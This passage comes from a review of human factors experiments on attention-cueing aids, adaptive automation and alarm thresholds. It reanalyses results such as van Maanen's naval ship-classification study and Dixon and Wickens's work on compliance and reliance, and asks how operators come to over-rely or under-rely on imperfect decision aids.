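
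The choice of highlights may also have limited the benefit. If a participant's marks and the ranking are both correct, the liberal aid highlights the fourth to eighth ships, which are the hardest to classify and the ones where mistakes matter least. The aid is more useful when she has made a gross error, because a marked ship that ranks twentieth will always be among her two weakest marked ships. Once she has corrected such errors, the aid keeps highlighting close calls.

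Even a cue that succeeds in directing attention can lower performance. *Evaluating Attention Management Systems for Dynamic Monitoring Tasks* (Gasse, Lingler and colleagues, 2025) tested two designs with 15 people on a dial-monitoring task. Participants were more likely to follow a moving "gaze bubble" than a set of ambient cues, but they performed significantly worse with the bubble than with the ambient cues or no aid. The study was small and did not compare liberal with conservative timing. It does show that guiding users' eyes, as highlighting did to a modest extent in van Maanen's earlier trial, will not necessarily improve their performance.

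### The liberal aid against the conservative aid

The two cueing aids differed only in timing, so comparing them isolates the effect of the policy. Average scores differed by 0.18 points in favour of the liberal aid.

"No significant difference" can mean that the difference is small or that the experiment was too imprecise to detect it. Here the estimate is fairly precise. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported F value, runs from about 0.4 points in favour of the conservative aid to 0.8 points in favour of the liberal one. This calculation assumes that the differences between each participant's scores varied about equally for each pair of aids. Any improvement in average scores from the conservative policy in this task was probably less than half a point, or under a third of the gain from fixed advice over no aid.

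It is less clear how far this result applies to conservative aids in general, because the paper reports neither the attention threshold nor how many highlights the conservative aid produced. If the threshold was high, the aid would have treated participants as inattentive most of the time and highlighted nearly the same ships as the liberal aid. If it was low, the aid would have highlighted very little, leaving participants almost unaided. The scores cannot distinguish these possibilities, because participants scored about the same with the liberal aid as with no aid.

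The researchers also do not report how accurately the aid estimated attention during the experiment. In their separate test, the attention model had done only moderately better than chance. Comparing the aid with one that removed the same number of highlights at random would have shown whether the attention estimate contributed anything.

A more basic limitation is that if the liberal aid's cues had no effect on performance, removing some of them could not do much harm, and removing the unnecessary ones would help little except by reducing distraction. A fairer test of the conservative policy would start with cues that have been shown to help, then measure how much of the benefit remains when the aid withholds them from users who seem attentive.

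After each trial, participants rated from −3 to 3 how understandable the aid's decision process was and how responsible they felt for the outcome. Ratings of understandability (F(2,72) = 0.42, p = .66) and responsibility (F(2,72) = 0.37, p = .69) also did not differ significantly between the three aids. This is slight evidence against the worry that users would be puzzled by highlights that depend on an invisible estimate of their attention. But the researchers had explained each aid just before the trial, and participants only rated their own understanding. The researchers could have tested it by asking why a particular ship was grey.

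### Whether cues eliminated over-reliance

Van Maanen and colleagues write that the cueing aids "must have eliminated inappropriate reliance on the support", because the aids indicated areas of interest without proposing an answer, so participants could not simply follow suggestions. They infer this from the design, and it covers only one kind of over-reliance, copying a wrong answer.

A participant could still over-rely on a cue by treating it as an instruction. Suppose her five marks and the ranking are both correct. The liberal aid highlights the fourth and fifth ships, which she has marked, and the sixth, seventh and eighth, which she has not. If she assumes that every highlight signals a mistake, she may unmark the fourth and fifth ships and mark the sixth and seventh. If the threats are evenly spaced, this lowers her score by 2.1 points, slightly more than the gap between fixed advice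 and the liberal aid. Nobody knows how often participants did this, but it could have lowered scores by as much as the cues seemed to.

She could also rely on the aid by assuming that ships it doesn't highlight need no attention. If the researchers have swapped the most threatening ship with the tenth and she has left the most threatening one unmarked, a liberal aid will probably not highlight it, because other unmarked ships rank higher. If she looks only at highlighted ships, she will never find it. In the paper's introduction, van Maanen and colleagues cite work by St. John and colleagues on military displays and warn that highlighting can make people less likely to detect important objects that the automation has wrongly left unhighlighted.

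The experiment was well suited to measuring both kinds of over-reliance. The researchers chose when the ranking would be wrong and by how many ships, and their system tracked participants' mouse clicks and gaze. For fixed advice, they could have counted how often participants marked a harmless ship that the aid had ranked too high, and compared this with how often participants marked such ships without an aid. For the cueing aids, they could have counted how often participants overlooked a threat that the aid had ranked too low.

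The researchers could also have compared scores from the periods when 20% of the top five were wrong with scores from the periods when 80% were wrong. Someone who copies fixed advice should do very well in the first and much worse in the second. If cues protect people from the aid's errors, scores should fall less with cues than without them. The published averages cover whole ten-minute trials, so they combine the two kinds of period.

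Lucassen had made a stronger claim before the 2011 paper appeared. His master's thesis, *Adaptive support of human attention allocation using cognitive models* (Lucassen, 2009), compared the same three kinds of aid on the same kind of task. He writes in the abstract that fixed support had shown negative effects of inappropriate reliance and that these were no longer present with adaptive support. This is a claim about what was observed, and comparing periods with few and many errors could have supported it.

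The abstract gives no figures for it, however, and the 2011 paper, on which Lucassen is second author, includes no such analysis. The two accounts also describe performance differently. Lucassen writes that adaptive support brought no significant improvement, while the later paper reports that participants did significantly worse with it than with fixed advice. If fixed advice misled participants during the periods with many errors, it must have helped them enough at other times to give them the best average. An organisation might still prefer cues if mistakes during the bad periods did much more harm, but the scoring in this experiment did not give those mistakes more weight.

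### Trust and competence

The only result in favour of the conservative aid was that good performers trusted it more than poor performers did. The researchers split participants into these two groups at the median of their scores without an aid. Average trust did not differ between the three aids (F(2,72) = 0.47, p = .63), but the effect of the aid on trust differed between the groups (F(2,72) = 3.17, p = .048). Trust in the conservative aid averaged 1.11 among good performers and −0.32 among poor performers (p = .02). The two groups did not differ in their trust in fixed advice or the liberal aid.

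These numbers do not match the paper's description of how it measured trust. According to the paper, participants estimated the aid's reliability from 0 to 100% correct, but an average of −0.32 is impossible on that scale. The values would fit the −3 to 3 scale that the researchers used for understandability and responsibility, so they may have used a similar question for trust or converted the answers without reporting it.

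The reported standard deviation of 0.29 for each group is also doubtful. With about 19 people in each group, such a small spread would give the difference of 1.43 a p-value far below the paper's .02. If 0.29 is instead the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, the difference has a t value of about 3.5 and an uncorrected p-value of about .001. Two groups and three aids produce six averages, which can be compared in 15 pairs. The Bonferroni correction therefore multiplies the p-value by 15, giving about .02, as in the paper. The standard deviation was therefore probably about 1.3, and the gap between the groups was large, at slightly more than one standard deviation.

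Van Maanen and colleagues interpret the result as an increase in trust among good performers, who they think are more likely to understand the task and how the aid affects performance. But average trust was about the same for all three aids, so higher trust in the conservative aid among good performers must have gone with lower trust among poor performers. The result could equally be described as a loss of trust among poor performers. The paper does not report whether good performers trusted the conservative aid significantly more than the liberal one, which is the comparison a designer choosing between the two policies would need. The ratings of understandability also do not support the proposed explanation, since they showed no significant interaction with competence (F(2,72) = 0.92, p = .40).

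Another explanation is that the two groups saw different amounts of the conservative aid. A good performer probably spends more time watching the ships near the borderline, so she gets fewer highlights and has fewer chances to notice the aid's errors. A poor performer who watches the wrong ships gets more highlights, many of them based on a faulty ranking. With the liberal aid and fixed advice, everyone sees five highlights whatever they do, which fits the finding that the groups did not differ there. Counting the highlights each participant received would help to test this idea.

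The finding would be more useful if it showed whose trust was justified. For fixed advice, half of the suggestions were right on average, so a participant who estimated 50% was well calibrated, but the paper does not compare participants' estimates with that figure. For a cue, it is unclear what counts as correct. A participant with perfect marks gets five highlights from the liberal aid and should act on none of them. She could call all five wrong because no change was needed, or right because they were the closest calls on the screen. Higher trust in an aid with so many errors in its ranking could easily be a mistake, and the good performers who reported higher trust did not gain more from the conservative aid than poor performers did.

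The statistical evidence is also weak. The researchers tested for an interaction with competence on four measures: performance, trust, understandability and responsibility. If competence made no difference to any of them, and the tests were independent, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one p-value below .05. The p-value for trust only just met that threshold. Dividing participants at the median made the analysis less precise, because two people with nearly identical scores could end up in different groups based on a single ten-minute trial. Other researchers have studied how skill affects reliance on aids, but only this experiment has found that good performers trust a conservative aid more, and no replication appears to have been published.

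## Laboratory experiments on aids triggered by the operator's state

Beyond the single naval experiment, a larger body of research covers adaptive automation, in which tasks shift between person and machine. Designers of these systems, like designers of cues, must ask whether help triggered by the operator's need does more good than constant help or the same amount of help at other times.

### Separating the timing of help from the amount

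A conservative aid signals less often than a liberal one, and at different moments. If people over-relied on it less, either difference could be the reason. An experimenter can separate these explanations with a yoked control, in which each participant who has a state-triggered aid is paired with a second participant whose aid replays the first aid's schedule.

Suppose Anna's aid lights up 24 times in ten minutes, each time because her gaze suggests that she is missing something. Ben does the same task and gets signals at the same moments, wherever he is looking, so only Anna's help depends on her own state. If people in Anna's position reliably do better than people in Ben's, the amount of help cannot be the reason. It could be the reason if Anna were instead compared with someone who had constant help or none.

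Yoking has its own problems. If Anna and Ben work through the same scenario, a hectic minute for her is probably hectic for him too, so the signals copied from her session will often reach him when he needs them. The experiment will then understate the value of good timing. It could also overstate that value if the signals distract Ben at bad moments, because Anna could then outperform him without gaining anything from her own aid. A third group with no aid would reveal this. Yoking would be harder in the naval task, because its highlights depended on which ships the participant had marked, and Anna's highlights might make no sense on Ben's screen. The experimenters would have to match the number of highlights instead.

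Researchers tested a system that switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control according to the participant's brain activity, recorded by electroencephalography (EEG). In the task, participants had to keep correcting a drifting marker. Earlier experiments with this system had found better performance and lower workload, but the extra switching alone might have produced these benefits. The new experiment therefore used a yoked design with three groups. One group got switches based on their own EEG, the yoked group got the same sequence of switches as the first, and a control group got a random sequence. Adaptive aiding improved performance and lowered the workload that participants reported, which suggests that the timing of the switches mattered.

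These results are encouraging for state-triggered help in general, but the system differed considerably from a conservative aid. EEG can indicate how engaged or busy an operator is, but not which of 24 ships she has overlooked. The system also took over the whole task, so participants had no cues to interpret. The reported benefits were in performance and workload, not over-reliance.

### Attention, workload and performance as triggers

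Systems that respond to the operator's state can be triggered by attention, workload or performance. An attention trigger uses gaze or clicks to estimate what the operator is looking at. A workload trigger uses signals such as EEG or heart rate to estimate how hard the operator is working. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal of such systems as keeping workload within a suitable range, because attention also slips when there is too little to do. A performance trigger uses what the operator recently got right or wrong. Lagu, in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, compared heart-rate and performance triggers by counting the errors people made.

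The three triggers can disagree about the same operator:

| Situation | Attention trigger | Workload trigger | Performance trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is overloaded but watching the right ship | No help | Help | Help only if she has started to make mistakes |
| She is relaxed and has overlooked a dangerous ship | Help | No help, unless the system also responds to underload | Help only after she has missed something |
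| She is calmly watching a dangerous ship and misjudges it | No help | No help | Help after the mistake |

Only the attention trigger matches the conservative policy. When a workload trigger succeeds, the result mostly applies to the first row of the table, where a conservative aid would do nothing. Performance triggers can catch the misjudgements that a conservative aid does not respond to, but they react late and require information about which of the operator's decisions were wrong. Experimenters have this information because they planted the errors, but a system on a real warship often would not.

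### Giving a task back to the operator

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) measured over-reliance directly, by recording whether participants noticed when the automation failed. Throughout three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation, participants had to do a tracking task, manage fuel, and monitor an automated engine-status system for failures.

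Everyone in one group took back the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, regardless of how well they were doing. The researchers call this model-based allocation. In another group, participants took the task back only if their monitoring up to then had fallen short of a set standard. The engine task stayed automated throughout for the control groups.

All the groups were poor at detecting failures during the first 40 minutes. The ten minutes of manual control then helped both adaptive groups detect significantly more failures once the automation was running again.

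The performance-based rule in this experiment was almost the reverse of a conservative aid's, so the result does not clearly support such aids. Participants who monitored badly lost the automation, whereas a conservative aid gives inattentive users more signals and withdraws signals from attentive ones, who least need to be pushed into doing the work themselves. The experiment also removed the automation completely, so participants had to deal with the engine on their own, while someone whose conservative aid stops signaling can keep looking at whatever she was already looking at.

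The result doesn't show that a system has to track individuals either, since the fixed schedule worked as well. But the experiment may have been a weak test of the difference between the two methods. If nearly everyone was detecting few failures, most people in the performance-based group probably got the task back, so their experience was much the same as that of the fixed-schedule group.

It is also unclear why manual control helped. Participants may have learned how the engine readings normally behave, or the change of activity may have broken the monotony. Researchers could test these explanations by giving another group ten minutes of an unrelated task instead. If learning is the reason, a conservative aid is unlikely to have the same effect, because it never makes the user practise without help.

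### Help triggered by workload or past performance

A performance trigger can also add help instead of removing it. In simulated missions where one person supervised several uninhabited vehicles, researchers brought in automation when the operator's accuracy at noticing changes on the display fell below a threshold. They compared this adaptive automation with static automation and manual control. With either kind of automation, people noticed more changes, had better situation awareness and had a lower workload than with manual control. Adaptive automation improved change detection and reduced workload significantly more than static automation did.

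In this experiment, help timed to the operator's need did work better than help that ignored it. The experiment had no yoked group, so it can't show how the same help would have worked at moments unrelated to need. Noticing changes is a useful sign that people are still watching the screen, but it doesn't measure how often they accepted the automation's mistakes.

Another simulation, in which people controlled several uninhabited aircraft, was closer to the naval experiment because physiological signals switched on priority cues as well as partial automation. The researchers compared this with letting participants switch on the same help themselves, and with no help. In the first session, people did slightly better when they controlled the help themselves than in the other two conditions. Performance with physiological activation improved over later sessions.

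*Coadaptive Aiding and Automation Enhance Operator Performance* is based on the theory that the user and the system can each adapt to the other. If so, the naval experiment may have been too short to test the conservative aid fairly, since each participant used it for only ten minutes. But more time would also let users learn to depend on it. Cues that people switch on themselves don't require the system to estimate attention, though they help only those who realise they need help.

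Johnson's meta-analysis, *Teaming with Technology*, pooled the results of experiments from 2000 to 2025. Adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust developed in a healthier way when the system adapted to events or the person's state and made its adaptations transparent. This gives some reason for a conservative aid to show users where it estimates their attention to be, which the naval aid did not do. The meta-analysis doesn't show that conservative cues deserve more trust than liberal ones, because it concerns shifts of work between people and machines.

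Researchers have recently tried to improve the trigger. In *Balancing the Mental Load* (2026), van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel compared a performance-triggered system with two systems that infer the user's cognitive state. The latter two use a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical framework for choosing actions when the relevant state is hidden. Each system assigns a probability to each possible state, for example 70% that the user is overloaded. It updates the probabilities with each new observation and chooses the action with the best expected result over time.

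Users made significantly fewer errors with the inferring systems, and their performance improved over time. Because the baseline was also adaptive, the experiment shows that one trigger can be better than another, but not that adaptive help is better than constant help. It also measured task errors rather than over-reliance. The method would still suit a conservative aid, because the decision to signal should depend on the probability of inattention, which the method could supply.

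### Cues triggered by gaze

Eijssen (2021) tested something close to a conservative aid in *Guiding the Eye Using the SEEV Model and Gaze-Contingent Feedback*, a study at Delft University of Technology. Twenty participants monitored an automated vehicle while doing a second task, either indicating cars driving next to them or watching for dials crossing a limit.

The prescriptive model was SEEV (salience, effort, expectancy and value). It predicts how people will divide their gaze among areas, based on how conspicuous each area is, how much effort it takes to look there, how likely it is to offer new information and how much that information matters. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked, and when this differed too much from the prediction, they got visual feedback to guide their attention.

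With the feedback, participants moved their eyes more and spread their attention over all the relevant areas, and the time they spent on each area came closer to the model's prediction. But they did significantly worse at the dial task, and their car spotting did not change.

One possible explanation is that SEEV predicts the share of time each area should get, not where a person should look at a given second. Suppose an area should get 10% of a participant's gaze but has had only 4%. Feedback may send her there just as a dial elsewhere nears its limit, so she misses the crossing even though her overall scanning improves. The naval aid avoided this problem because its ranking depended on what the ships were doing at that moment.

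Like the gaze bubble that Gasse and colleagues tested, Eijssen's gaze-triggered feedback guided people's eyes without improving their performance. However, Eijssen compared it only with no feedback, so constant feedback might have been even worse. The experiment measured scanning and performance, but not whether participants stopped scanning on their own because they expected a prompt.

In *Attention Guidance Agents with Eye-tracking*, Durant, Wilkins and colleagues give two reasons why gaze-triggered cues might still be worth having. People absorbed in one problem can miss even a conspicuous alert elsewhere, which psychologists call cognitive tunnelling. Simultaneous alerts also compete for the user's attention, so she has to work out which to deal with first. An aid that leaves out whatever she is already dealing with would reduce this competition.

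A system developed at Royal Holloway, University of London, runs on a simulated cockpit with three tasks: responding to lights and scales, keeping a drifting target centred, and managing fuel pumps. Each task has its own software agent, which monitors the task and receives data on where the user is looking. The agent can highlight the whole task or draw an arrow at the user's point of gaze, directed towards whatever needs attention. The arrow is a promising answer to cognitive tunnelling because it appears where the user is sure to see it.

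Durant and colleagues tested the system on simulated users. This can show whether the software works as designed, but not whether people benefit from it. They found little stronger evidence in earlier work. Five people who tried a gaze-guided system for air traffic control reported somewhat lower workload, but its developers did not present clear figures comparing performance with a baseline.

### Cues that stay on

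In *Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays* (2005), St. John and colleagues tested always-present cues on a simulated air-defence display with experienced US Navy personnel. An algorithm continuously assessed how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the less threatening ones, regardless of where the user was looking. People responded to threats faster than with an ordinary display. They also distrusted the algorithm enough to spot-check the dimmed aircraft, and dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be threats. The case against liberal aids, by contrast, assumes that people come to depend on such cues.

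These users seem largely to have avoided overlooking threats that the aid did not highlight. They were experienced, unlike the students in the naval experiment, and they knew enough about aircraft to question what they saw. The finding shows that constant cues do not always make users complacent, but it does not show that novices would be equally careful.

Eisma (2021), in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*, reports a more mixed result from a task modelled on air traffic control. Participants had to detect conflicts between aircraft, and some had an on-screen diagram that gave extra visual feedback. Those with the diagram found the task easier and detected more conflicts, with about the same rate of false alarms. But they spent much of their time looking at the diagram instead of other relevant parts of the display.

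That trade was worthwhile in this experiment because detection improved. It would be more dangerous if the diagram were wrong, since people would have spent less time on the information that could reveal the error. Testing for over-reliance would require some trials with a faulty diagram. A conservative version might reduce the time people spend looking at the aid, but it could also improve detection less.

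### Guiding the operator or deciding for her

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) compared two kinds of aid that calculate where the operator's attention should go, one that suggests it and one that enforces it. Participants sent eight simulated robots into a building to fetch tokens and had eight minutes to get them out again. Their score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

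The researchers used records of earlier users to build a simulation of the whole team and searched for the best order for attending to the robots. The simulation predicted that people would score nearly three points more by following this order. Twelve new participants then tried three versions of the system. In the manual version, they chose each robot themselves. In the guided version, the screen highlighted the recommended robots in orange, but they still chose. In the automatic version, they pressed a button marked "Next" and the software chose.

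The predicted gain did not appear. Average scores were lowest in the automatic version, but the three versions did not differ significantly (F(2,33) = 0.50, p = .61). The researchers used a test meant for separate groups of people, which made a real difference harder to detect. Van Maanen and colleagues did the same when they compared fixed advice with no aid.

The guided version worked like a liberal aid, because its highlights did not depend on where the user was looking. Participants' choices matched the recommendations about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% when they could not see any, so the highlights seem to have changed only about one choice in ten. Several participants said a highlight had sometimes alerted them to a robot they would otherwise have missed. This looks more like occasional help than heavy dependence, but agreement with the recommendations can measure over-reliance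 only if the researchers also know which recommendations were bad.

In the automatic version, participants' choices matched the recommendations more than 95% of the time. They took about 1.6 seconds longer to deal with each robot than in the manual version, apparently because they first had to understand the situation of a robot they had not chosen. They reported less workload, but eight of the 12 liked this version least. Eight liked the guided version best.

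Crandall and colleagues concluded that systems should guide attention rather than dictate it. The scores alone do not establish this, but the experiment also showed that the model was fragile. A computer upgrade before the second study had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time for a visual search from 20 seconds to 15, and the original predictions no longer fitted. A conservative aid also depends on a model of its user, so new equipment could make its estimates of attention inaccurate. Users who can overrule the aid have some protection when that happens.

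Van Maanen and colleagues found that people might have done better by giving up more control in a pattern-learning task. The 43 students predicted which of three buttons would be correct, saw the prediction of an aid that was right about 70% of the time, and then chose whose prediction to follow. Each student did two runs of 101 trials. The researchers later used the recorded data to simulate one system that always decided whom to follow and another that chose adaptively between its own decision and the student's.

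Both systems estimated reliability from past results:

estimated reliability = (correct predictions + 1) ÷ (all predictions + 3)

Before there are any results, the estimate is one in three, the chance of guessing the right button. If the aid has been right in 7 of 10 trials and the student in 5 of 10, the estimates are 0.62 and 0.46, so the system follows the aid when the aid and the student disagree. The actual systems also gave less weight to older results. The adaptive system applied the same method again to estimate whether the student or the machine was better at deciding whom to follow.

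Across all trials, the students' final choices were right 66% of the time. The system that always decided was right 70% of the time and the one that adapted to the person 69%, a difference that was not significant.

The most informative trials are those where only the student or only the aid had predicted correctly, because they show whether people relied on the right one. The students chose correctly in 58.7% of these trials, and the system that always decided chose correctly in 66.4%. But the aid was right in 65.8%, so a student who always copied it would have done almost as well as the system. The students' main problem was therefore under-reliance, and a policy designed to make people rely less on the aid would probably have made their results worse.

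This was a simulation, so no people experienced the system's decisions. Van Maanen and colleagues tested related systems with people who classified areas from simulated drone footage. Team performance was slightly but not significantly higher with support than without it, though weaker performers did improve significantly. Participants were less satisfied when the system could take over the choice of whom to follow than when it only advised them. Similarly, most of Crandall's participants disliked letting the software choose their next robot.

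## Experiments on how readily an alarm sounds

Experiments on alarm thresholds vary how much evidence of an event a device needs before it signals, not its estimate of the user's attention, so they are only indirect evidence about liberal and conservative aids. They are still relevant because raising an alarm's threshold, like making an aid conservative, makes it signal less often and changes what its silence means. Some of these experiments also record what people do when the device is wrong, which the naval experiment did not report.

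### False alarms, misses and rare events

Moving the threshold of an imperfect detector trades false alarms against misses. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, simulated one detector at two thresholds. At the first, called "middle" in the table below, it catches 87% of real events and wrongly fires on 13% of harmless ones. At the low threshold, the figures are 99.6% and 65%. The figures for a high threshold follow from the same model. Suppose the detector makes 10,000 checks, and 100 of them involve a real threat:

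| Threshold | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 50 | 106 | 32% |
| Middle | 87 | 13 | 1,287 | 6% |
| Low | 99.6 | 0.4 | 6,435 | 1.5% |

Most alarms are false at every threshold because there are 99 harmless cases for each threat, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces many false alarms. The detector itself is fairly good. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, where 40% of the items were defective, 82% of its alarms at the middle threshold were correct.

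Silence is much more trustworthy when events are rare. At the middle threshold, a threat is present in only 13 of 8,626 silences, so a user could rely on silence hundreds of times before missing a threat. Several of the experiments below had an event in 40% or 50% of trials, which gave participants far more chances to see the device miss an event than most real operators get.

Designers often accept many false alarms because a miss would be worse. Systems that search sonar images for naval mines typically use a low threshold for this reason, according to *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021).

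A detector can be accurate overall even if most of its alarms are false. At the middle threshold, the detector in the table is right in 87% of its checks, although 94% of its alarms are false. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, pooled 12 studies and estimated that automation improves performance if it is right more than 65% of the time. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 72%. They found no statistically reliable link between the benefit of automation and either its false-alarm rate or the share of its alarms that were correct, so designers cannot use the analysis to decide how many false alarms are too many. The 65% criterion is also hard to apply because a system's accuracy depends on how many of its correct silences are counted. A system for predicting conflicts between aircraft met the criterion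 when they counted all its correct silences but not when they counted none.

### Responses to alarms and to silence

In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), Meyer gave students a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production plant, with a warning light whose validity he varied. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding throughout the experiment to warnings that were not valid, so practice alone did not eliminate this form of over-reliance.

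Based on these results, Meyer suggested that compliance and reliance on silence are separate dimensions of trust. If they are, false alarms should damage only compliance, and misses should damage only reliance on silence.

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports roughly this pattern in two drone simulations with 32 and 24 people, including some licensed pilots. Participants flew the drone, searched for targets and monitored its systems for failures. With unreliable aids, they handled system failures worse when the aid gave false alarms, and did worse on the other tasks when it missed failures. The second effect makes sense because a user who expects misses has to keep checking the systems, which takes attention from the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two responses were relatively independent.

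But each participant in these early studies met only a few errors, typically two or three of one kind. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, designed a stronger test. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 scored trials. The four groups had different help:

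| Group | Failures with an alarm (of 40) | False alarms (in 40 trials without a failure) |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – |
| Perfect alarm | 40 | 0 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 |

Both faulty alarms were right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told participants which kind of error to expect. When an alarm sounded for a real failure, people with the miss-prone alarm responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect one (0.41 seconds), so misses had not weakened their compliance. People with the false-alarm-prone device took 1.69 seconds, slower than the 0.91 seconds of people who had no alarm. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings, with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for the miss-prone group and 3.03 without an aid.

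The participants with false alarms were slow, apparently because they were checking the gauge, but they still reported a failure on 35% of false alarms. The miss-prone group reported all but 5% of the failures that their alarm missed. At least in this task, people compensated well for an alarm's misses when they knew its silence was unreliable.

### Whether false alarms weaken reliance on silence

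Dixon and colleagues argued that false alarms also make people rely less on the alarm's silence. Their main evidence is how well participants kept the target centred early in each trial, before any failure or alarm, when someone relying on the device could have ignored the gauge. Tracking error averaged 243 in the false-alarm group and 182 in the miss-prone group, though the difference was not significant. It averaged 131 with the perfect alarm and 98 with no aid. (The paper describes performance as better with the perfect alarm than with no aid, so these two figures may be swapped.) On trials with neither a failure nor an alarm, the false-alarm group again tracked significantly worse than the perfect-alarm group.

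This may have an explanation other than participants distrusting silence. The false-alarm-prone device sounded in 90% of trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Participants who expected an alarm at any moment had good reason to look at the gauge beforehand, so that they could judge the alarm when it came. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but pointed out that people who had prepared should have responded faster, not slower. They also suggested that frequent sounds disrupt attention, or that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the device as generally unreliable. The trials without an alarm cannot settle the question, because each participant in the false-alarm group had only eight of them and could not know during the first few seconds that no alarm would come.

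*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) reports an experiment that avoids some of these problems. Sixty students had to find the digit 3 in blurred images, and a red or green light before each image indicated whether a 3 was likely. The researchers varied the accuracy of one colour and held the other constant. When green was right 90% of the time, students should have relied on it equally whether red was right 75% or 95% of the time, but they relied on it only when red was right 95% of the time (p = .004 for the difference). Varying the accuracy of green between 75% and 95% did not significantly change their compliance with red.

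The aid with the less accurate red light was also less accurate overall, so participants may have lost trust in the whole aid. However, the two aids whose green lights differed in accuracy had an equally large gap in overall accuracy, and compliance did not differ between them. With only 15 people in each group, a small effect on compliance could have gone unnoticed. The idea that false alarms are more noticeable than misses does not explain the result well, because every trial had a coloured light and ended with feedback, which made misses just as visible. The researchers suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, and so stop relying on silence when they lose trust in the device for any reason.

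In the newest test, *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people a collision-avoidance aid for simulated drones and made its false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the silence of the false-alarm-prone one. This supports the distinction between compliance and reliance, but there could still be a spill-over in which false alarms weaken reliance on silence, though less than misses do. Detecting it would require comparing reliance on a false-alarm-prone aid with reliance on an accurate one.

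Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure reliance. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a presentation on the same drone experiment, defines it as agreement with the aid when there is no signal. By that measure, Dixon and colleagues would have found almost no spill-over either. Their participants agreed with correct silences 92% of the time with the false-alarm-prone device and 93% with the perfect one. Their tracking did change, however, which suggests that they checked more before reaching the same answers. False alarms therefore probably do make people check more when the aid is silent, but their final answers may not show it.

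Eye movements would be more direct evidence, but the existing data have supported both sides. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues reported that a miss-prone aid drew pilots' gaze away from another task, while a false-alarm-prone aid delayed their response to alerts. That pattern fits two separate responses, but Dixon and colleagues later cited the same study as evidence that false alarms also draw attention to the gauges. They acknowledged that the study had too little statistical power for a strong claim.

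Findings on how false alarms and misses affect trust are mixed. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (2025) cites research in which false alarms typically reduced trust less than misses, while Knocton and colleagues cite research in which false alarms did more harm because people notice them more. Jackson and colleagues found that both errors lowered trust by similar amounts. According to Yamani, trust statistically accounted for some of the effect of errors on compliance, but not for their effect on reliance. A trust questionnaire might therefore not detect a change in how often people check.

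### Threshold shifts as a measure of dependence

Signal detection theory can distinguish dependence on an alarm from coincidental agreement by measuring how far the alarm shifts the user's own decision threshold. Agreement rates don't show this difference because a user who agrees with the alarm might have made the same decision without it.

Douer and Meyer's participants judged whether a rectangle came from a batch of intact or defective items. Defective items were usually longer, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. A red light meant that the aid classified the item as defective, and a green light meant intact. A participant who relies on the aid will reject shorter items when the light is red and accept longer ones when it is green, whereas one who ignores it will use the same cut-off length for both colours. The difference between a participant's two cut-offs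 measures how much weight she gives to the aid.

The theory also gives the best cut-off for each colour. Participants gained one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. If p is the chance that the item is defective, given the light, and d′ is the participant's own sensitivity, then

β = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [(1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2)]

best cut-off = ln β ÷ d′

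The cut-off is measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the average intact and the average defective item. With no aid, p is 0.4, so β is 1 and the best cut-off is 0. If a red light raises p to 0.82, β falls to about 0.15. A participant with a d′ of 1 should then set her cut-off at about −1.9 and reject all but the shortest items.

In the second of their two experiments, 30 students with a d′ of 1 each used the detector from the table above at both its middle and its low threshold:

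| Aid's threshold | Light | Light correct | Best cut-off | Average cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Red | 82% | −1.95 | −1.0 |
| Middle | Green | 91% | 1.95 | 1.0 |
| Low | Red | 51% | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Low | Green | 99% | 4.6 | 0.6 |

With the middle threshold, participants moved their cut-offs only about half as far as they should have. With the low threshold, they gave the red light almost the right weight but the green light far too little. They relied less on a green light that was right 99% of the time than on one that was right 91% of the time. A spill-over from false alarms would produce this result, but Douer and Meyer did not design the experiment to test for one. The low-threshold aid showed a green light in only about ten of the 50 trials in each scored block, so participants had few chances to learn how accurate it was, and the estimate of their cut-off is based on few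 decisions.

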